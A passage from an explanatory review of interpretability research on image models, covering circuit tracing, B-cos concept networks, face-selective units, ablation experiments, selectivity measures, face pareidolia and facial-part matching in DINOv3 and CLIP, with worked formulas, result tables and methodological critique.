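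The importance of a link from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the class score and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over many images. If $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the score by 2, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The search starts with the most important features in the last layer, then finds the features in the layer before that matter most to those, and so on.

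Kim and colleagues pruned and rescaled some of the backward paths to reduce noise in the transformers' gradients. The table shows the percentage of the class score that the circuits preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sparse features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Raw units, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
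| Sparse features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Sparse features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

They also tested the connections inside the circuits by ablating the chosen features at one layer and measuring how much the chosen features in later layers fell. In the supervised model, the later features fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. This gap is smaller than the one in the table, but the test is better evidence that the earlier features influence the later ones.

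In a circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate the early layers. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and features for round fruits appear in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the class score with a feature's own activation, which let them trace how the network builds that feature. One feature in layer 3 of the supervised transformer responds to the upper half of a curve. Its circuit starts with colour contrasts in layer 0, which feed a line detector in layer 1. Line features feed a simpler curve detector in layer 2, and line and curve features together produce the layer 3 feature. Researchers had already found similar steps in InceptionV1, so convolutional networks and transformers may build curve detectors in much the same way.

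Another layer 3 feature is active on the left side of objects. In its circuit, features for narrow areas of the image combine into a feature for a broader area, which then helps locate the object's left side. One node in this circuit is a layer 2 error node, so part of the explanation is something the autoencoder failed to capture.

Kim and colleagues also found "graffiti" in a freight car circuit, along with "container" and "wheel". For seven classes with known shortcuts, they ablated one misleading feature, which they had identified from a single image. They measured how well the class score separated real examples from images that showed only the misleading feature. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses each class's whole training set reached 0.917.

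The model's main omission is what happens between the layers. It can show that lines contribute to a curve, but not whether attention or the MLP combines them. Because it averages features over all tokens, it also loses where in the image they were active.

### Building the concepts into the network

FaCT removes the gap between a network and its substitute by making the substitute the network. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, start from a B-cos network, a type of network whose layers have no bias terms and compute

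$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}$$

for each unit, where $\hat w$ has length 1. For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Take $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $x = (24, 7)$ and $B = 2$. The inner product is 14.4 + 5.6 = 20 and the cosine is 0.8, so the output is 16. The two inputs contribute 0.8 × 14.4 = 11.52 and 0.8 × 5.6 = 4.48.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder without encoder biases at a middle layer and pass only its reconstruction to the rest of the network. For a given image, every step is a weighted sum, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class logit, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation. In their school bus example, an early "yellow" concept supplies 4.3% of the logit. Classes share concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When the network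 labelled a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts for balls and jerseys contributed to the scores for both sports.

Adding the autoencoder to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

The contributions add up exactly to the output, but removing an input can change the output by a different amount than its contribution. If the second input in the example drops to zero, the cosine also changes, to 0.6, and the output falls by 7.36, to 14.4 × 0.6 = 8.64, although that input contributed only 4.48. The contributions still rank concepts well. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, the logit and the accuracy fell faster than with other measures of importance. In an earlier layer, part of the sharp fall came from a few concepts that contribute to every decision, but the ranking was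 still the best when they did not delete those concepts.

FaCT's results also apply only to FaCT. The 4.3% for "yellow" comes from a B-cos network with an autoencoder inside it, and an ordinary ResNet-50 or CLIP may recognise the same bus differently.

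## What the localisation of faces shows

Neuroscientists have found neurons in monkeys that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and an area of the human brain, the fusiform face area, that does the same. Researchers who look for faces in image models have borrowed methods from this work, including its central measure, selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to others. Faces also suit these experiments because researchers can control whether a network's training images include faces and whether it is trained to label them.

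ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories don't include "face", although many of the photographs contain one. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* notes that networks trained on these categories still develop face-selective units. Some face-selective units exist before any training, so finding them in a trained network isn't enough to conclude that it learned about faces because they helped it recognise other things.

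### Face-selective units in an untrained network

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, 200 of each, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to any non-face class, with p < 0.001 in a rank test. They treated each position of each channel as a separate unit, so the fifth layer has 13×13×256 = 43,264 units. On average, 250 of them were face-selective.

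| Convolutional layer | Face-selective units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.491% |
| 4 | 0.534% |
| 5 | 0.579% |

A unit that responds equally to every class has at most a 0.05% chance of passing this test. Chance could explain the number of face units in the first two layers, but the last three have about ten times as many as chance would produce. This network is untrained, so the increase from layer to layer comes from the architecture, in which each layer combines a larger part of the image through another non-linear step. In a trained network, the same increase would look like a progression from simple features to learned objects, so finding face units in late layers is not evidence that training put them there.

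To measure how selective a unit is, Baek and colleagues divided the difference between its average responses by the typical spread of those responses:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{face}} - \bar R_{\text{nonface}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{face}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{nonface}}^2)/2}}$$

If a unit's average response is 3 to faces and 1 to other pictures, and both sets of responses have a standard deviation of 2, its index is 1. The average index in the untrained fifth layer was close to the average for 158 neurons recorded in monkeys.

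Random weights can produce face-selective units because each unit responds to some arbitrary pattern, and among tens of thousands of patterns a few resemble a face. Faces have a simple, regular layout, which makes a chance match more likely. Consistent with this, 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes also had selective units in the untrained network, and classes whose pictures produced more similar activations tended to have more such units (correlation 0.59).

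Baek and colleagues argue that the units respond to whole faces, because they responded less to scrambled ones. That comparison is partly circular, since scrambled faces were among the pictures used to select the units. The units also responded less to a second kind of control picture, which keeps the texture of a face but not its layout. This is better evidence, because these pictures were not used to select the units.

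They then trained the network on three sets of images:

| Training images | Face-selective units analysed | Selectivity compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | – |
| 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| All 1,000 ImageNet categories | 3,561 | Lower |
| ImageNet plus a "face" category | 3,585 | Higher |

Training on ImageNet made the units less selective for faces, even though its photographs contain faces. Selectivity increased only when the network was trained to name faces. A researcher who attributed face-selective units in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to that training would have the direction of the effect wrong, at least on this measure.

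Decoding results also need to be compared with those from an untrained network. Baek and colleagues trained a classifier to detect faces from the random network's face-selective units, and it did almost as well as one that used the whole layer. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) similarly estimated the distance of objects from the camera using a vision transformer with random weights. The average error was about 0.107, and pretraining reduced it by only 23%. Much of the untrained model's accuracy probably comes from its position vectors, since the bottom of a photograph usually shows what is nearest.

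### Object-trained networks with a new last layer

In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained only the last layer of five ImageNet-trained networks to tell faces from objects. All five exceeded 97% accuracy on new images. Among the units that feed this layer, 10–20% had activations that correlated with correct face classifications, 20–30% with correct object classifications, and fewer than 10% with both.

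These percentages are much higher than those from the untrained AlexNet, but the criterion was much looser. With a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5% of units would pass by chance.

The face units must have existed before the retraining, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as emerging during it. Every layer below the last one was frozen, so a given photograph activates the units in those layers in exactly the same way before and after. The retraining adjusted the last layer to use features that already separated faces from objects.

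It is less clear whether the original training included human faces. Zhao and colleagues say it didn't, because ImageNet's faces were blurred, while Baek and colleagues describe ImageNet as containing faces. A second experiment avoids this problem by using Caltech-256, a smaller collection of objects. After eight assistants removed the pictures of people, the researchers trained the networks on two versions of the rest, one with animals and one without. The shares of face and object units did not differ significantly between the versions, so animal faces don't seem to explain the result.

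The retrained ImageNet networks were also 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to recognise a face when it was upside down. Four of the five networks showed no comparable drop for objects. This resembles a well-known effect in people. But the last layer had learned from thousands of faces, presumably most of them upright, so the preference for upright faces may have come from that layer rather than the object features.

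### Removing face units

None of these counts shows whether a network needs its face units. Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, using a VGG-16 they had trained both to identify people and to categorise objects. Miao (2025) describes the setup in *Competitive Retraining Reveals Resilience Reallocation*, a follow-up with the same network. The network learned 1,714 faces and 423 object categories. The face-specific units were the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most reduced face recognition, and the object-specific units were the equivalent 20% for objects.

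Removing the face-specific filters damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing the object-specific filters did the reverse. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages served both tasks and only the final stages were specialised. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers.

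This is stronger evidence than selectivity because it measures what the network loses. But the 20% is a cutoff, so it doesn't measure how much of the layer is devoted to faces. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* also warns that lesioning one area at a time can mislead, even when two lesions have opposite effects. Suppose one filter adds 3 points to face accuracy and 2 to object accuracy, and another adds 2 and 3. Removing the first hurts faces more and removing the second hurts objects more. Yet both filters serve both tasks, so the size of the difference matters as much as its direction.

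Identifying a particular person seems to depend on many units. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a VGG-16 trained on faces. They called a unit identity-selective if its responses differed significantly between people, and found such units in every layer. Some stood out for one person and others for several. The researchers then switched off different sets of units and trained a classifier to identify the celebrities from each layer's activations:

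| Units switched off | Effect on identification |
|---|---|
| 10% at random in every convolutional layer | Small loss, mainly in later layers |
| 30–50% at random | Large loss in later layers, little in earlier ones |
| 70–90% at random | Identification fails |
| All units selective for one person | Similar to losing 10% at random |
| All units selective for several people | Close to the intact network |

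Wang and colleagues removed every unit selective for one person, and the remaining units still carried enough information to identify people. This would be unlikely if a person's identity depended on a few dedicated units. But they trained a classifier on the damaged network's activations, and it could learn to rely on whatever units were left. The network's own output layer can't adapt in this way, so its accuracy might have fallen further. The experiment is good evidence that identity information is distributed and redundant, but weaker evidence about which units the network uses.

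The number of selective units was also a poor indicator of where identity information was. The last five layers had very different shares of identity-selective units, but the classifier identified people about equally well from all of them.

### Why a selective unit can be a poor detector

Some researchers have called individual units "object detectors". In one version of the definition, a unit qualifies if more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most show the same kind of object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that this and similar measures exaggerate selectivity. They examined thousands of AlexNet units with 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. For one unit in the sixth layer, which responds to monarch butterflies, the measures gave very different impressions:

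| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision: share of the top 60 images that show monarchs | 0.98 |
| Class-conditional selectivity: $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$ | 0.92 |
| Informedness at the best threshold: recall + specificity − 1 | 0.82 |
| Share of all monarchs that are in the top 60 | 0.05 |

In the second row, $\mu_A$ is the average activation for monarchs and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is the average for all other images. A score of 0.92 means the first is 24 times the second. In the third row, recall is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it.

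The unit is an excellent butterfly detector on the first two measures, but 72 of the 1,241 monarchs didn't activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also report that more than 99% of the images above its best threshold showed something else, though their other figures imply slightly less than 99%. Across all the units tested, the highest recall without any false alarms was 8%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the rarity of monarchs, which make up about one in 580 of the photographs. A unit that responded to 90% of monarchs and only 10% of other photographs would respond to about 1,117 monarchs and 72,000 other photographs, so 98% of its responses would be false alarms. The same problem affects faces. If a face unit has an index of 1 and its responses are normally distributed, 69% of faces and 31% of other photographs will exceed a threshold halfway between its average responses to the two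 groups. In a set of 1,000 photographs with 10 faces, that is about 7 faces and 305 other photographs.

The evidence doesn't support calling these units detectors, but a poor detector can still contribute to recognition because later layers combine it with many other units. Gale and colleagues accept that the butterfly unit responds to features that are more common in monarchs. They also cite an ablation study in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt recognition of the corresponding categories more than others. Selectivity can therefore be a clue to what a unit contributes, but it doesn't prove that the unit represents the whole object by itself.

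### Faces seen in objects

People often see faces in things like electrical outlets and wood grain, which is called face pareidolia. Pictures of these things have the layout of a face but contain no actual face, so they can help show whether a network responds to the layout or to actual faces. The ImageNet-trained networks of Zhao and colleagues labelled 13–20% of pareidolia pictures as faces, compared with 5–7% of ordinary objects. When the original training left out people and animals, the difference shrank to 2–11 percentage points and was not significant in two of the five networks.

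Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, studied how training affects whether a network represents pareidolia pictures more like faces or more like objects. They trained five copies of VGG-16 on different tasks, using images from the same collection, and showed each copy 32 faces, 32 pareidolia pictures and 32 matching objects. At every layer, they measured how different the activations were for each of the 4,560 pairs of pictures. They compared the results with two idealised patterns, one in which pareidolia pictures resemble faces and one in which they resemble objects. The table gives the highest correlation with each pattern after controlling for the other.

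| Training task | Pareidolia resembles faces | Pareidolia resembles objects |
|---|---|---|
| Identify faces and categorise objects | 0.25 (layer 14) | 0.36 (layer 13) |
| Categorise objects | 0.31 (layer 13) | 0.43 (layer 13) |
| Categorise objects and detect faces | Above 0.11 in all but the last layer | 0.32 (layer 14) |
| Identify faces | 0.12 (layer 2) | 0.58 (layer 13) |
| Identify faces and detect objects | 0.13 (layer 2) | 0.55 (layer 14) |

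A network trained only to categorise objects represented illusory faces (pareidolia) as somewhat similar to real ones through most of its layers. Networks trained to identify faces but not to categorise objects separated the two early and strongly. Illusory faces became more similar to objects than to real faces at layer 5 in the network trained on both tasks, but only around layer 13 in the one trained on objects alone. The networks all had the VGG-16 architecture, so the layer at which they separated real from illusory faces depended on the training task.

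Gupta and Dobs also compared the networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people who had seen the same pictures. The brain responses to pareidolia most resembled those to real faces after 165 milliseconds and those to objects after 255 milliseconds. The three networks that categorised objects matched the recordings better than the other two did (peak correlations of 0.13–0.14 and 0.07–0.08, respectively). Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, adding face identification to object categorisation did not improve the match.

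Gupta and Dobs then covered parts of the pareidolia pictures to see which parts led a network to classify the pictures as faces. On a scale from 0 to 1, the "eyes" scored 0.72 in the network trained on both identification and categorisation, and between 0.42 and 0.52 in the others. Gupta and Dobs conclude that only the network trained on both tasks relied on the features that people use. Their conclusion is fair for eyes but too strong for mouths, because in three of the other four networks the "mouth" scored 0.63–0.65 for the answer "face" and only 0.30–0.37 for "object".

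A model's verbal answer is harder to interpret. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested six models on 400 regions of photographs in which people had seen a face, but not a human one. The models had to classify each region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The paper repeated the test with a piece of background from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 shuffled tiles, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table shows the percentage of times each model chose "human" when the prompt defined this as "a human face". The last model, a ViT, takes no text input, so it chose the category whose pictures were most similar to the image.

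| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but the controls show that only LLaVA's answer depends on the layout of the face. Qwen2-VL chose "human" even for a blank patch and with no image at all, so its answer came from the wording of the prompt. Both versions of CLIP chose "human" at least as often when the face was in pieces as in any other condition.

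Wording also affected LLaVA. It chose "human" for 11% of the regions when the prompt gave only the category names. It chose "human" for 96% of the regions and for every blank patch when the prompt mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened the definition to include such patterns. More detailed category texts, with concrete descriptions for "other", had the opposite effect on CLIP, which then favoured intact regions over all three controls.

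These tests examine only the models' outputs, but they are useful to researchers who study the internals. A researcher who traced Qwen2-VL's answer "human" back through its layers might find a circuit that produces a default response to the prompt and has nothing to do with faces. Running the controls first would show whether the model gives that answer by default.

### Matching the parts of two faces

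Telling a nose from a mouth requires more than detecting a face. In *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models*, Al-Zyoud and El Saddik (2026) tested whether DINOv3 distinguishes facial parts without any training on faces. They used a version with 24 layers, or blocks, that divides each face into 784 patches. A separate model, FaRL, labelled the patches as brows, eyes, nose, mouth, skin or hair. For each patch of one person's face, the researchers found the patch of another person's face with the most similar activations and checked whether it had the same label. The table gives the percentage of correct matches across 200 pairs of faces.

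| Part | Block 18 | Block 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Right brow | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| Left brow | 58.5 | 43.7 |
| Right eye | 44.3 | 54.4 |
| Left eye | 69.3 | 52.3 |
| Mouth | 87.8 | 91.9 |
| Nose | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Skin | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Hair | 72.3 | 71.2 |

No single layer was best for all face parts. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both blocks, at 83.0% and 82.3%, because skin and hair make up about nine tenths of the patches. Accuracy differed more for the smaller parts, with block 18 better for brows and block 24 better for noses and mouths. Results for the eyes were mixed and changed noticeably in another set of measurements, as might be expected for parts that cover only one or two patches.

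Al-Zyoud and El Saddik give more weight to another comparison, in which block 18 looks much better than block 24. In block 18, patches from the same part of two faces were on average 4.93 times as similar as patches from different parts, compared with 1.48 times in block 24. But only in block 18 did the researchers subtract the average from each of the 1,024 dimensions, which removes whatever all patches have in common. A shared component can raise the cosine similarity of two vectors without changing the difference between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (1, 1) to both raises it to 0.8. Some of the gap between the blocks may come from this subtraction, so the matching results are the better evidence.

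Averaged over brows, eyes, nose and mouth, CLIP's matching accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 68.6% for DINOv3's block 18. The researchers then restricted the search to the correct part, so that a brow patch could match only brow patches, and measured how often the match was in roughly the right place. The two models did about equally well on this test, with 26.0% for CLIP and 25.6% for DINOv3. The researchers conclude that CLIP represents the layout of a face but can't reliably identify its parts.

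A model's activations can encode layout without encoding identity. If they encoded only "upper left of the face", the model would match a brow to whatever was in that position on the other face, which might be a brow, an eyelid or skin. It could still choose a sensible match if the search were limited to brow patches, because that limit supplies the identity of the part, which the model must recognise for itself in the first test.

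The evidence supports the second half of the conclusion better than the first. CLIP clearly identified parts less well. But the models' equal scores on the restricted test aren't good evidence that either knows the layout, because both scored about half of the 50% that Al-Zyoud and El Saddik give as the chance level. One possible cause of the low scores is that the faces weren't perfectly aligned, since a shift of one or two patches can be larger than an eye.

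A control that matched patches by position alone would help settle the question. The reported baseline of 23% is for random matches, but the faces were cropped in a standard way, so matching by position should score considerably higher. The comparison also includes several blocks of DINOv3 but only one set of activations from CLIP, whose other layers might do better. The two models were trained on different images as well as different tasks, so the training objective is a less certain explanation for the gap between them than for the differences between the five VGG-16s.

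### Claims that still need an intervention

Of the claims about faces, the separation of face and object processing has the best causal support, because it was tested by removing units from a network that had learned both tasks and measuring its performance. For networks trained only on objects, the evidence is selectivity and correlations, which don't show whether the face units help the networks recognise anything. Researchers could test this by checking whether removing the face units lowers accuracy on categories that often include people more than removing equally active units that aren't selective for faces.

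The results on facial parts also measure what can be decoded, since the researchers compared DINOv3's activations without changing them. *From Edges to Depth* describes a further test, in which researchers found a direction that encodes distance from the camera and removed it from the activations. The error in estimated distance rose by 165%, whereas removing any other direction changed it by less than 1%. They then transferred activations between runs and found that the effect faded in later layers, which suggests that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer rather than only carrying it forward.

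The same procedure could test whether DINOv3's block 24 relies on the "nose" information in block 18. A researcher would remove the nose direction at block 18 and repeat the matching at block 24. If noses still matched, the later blocks would be recovering the information from something else, and block 18 would be one of several places where noses can be decoded. For CLIP, the test could start with the feature that Li and colleagues labelled "face" at layer 7. In both models, the test should also include an output that depends on the facial part, such as a classifier for glasses or smiles, because accurate matching doesn't establish that the model uses the information.
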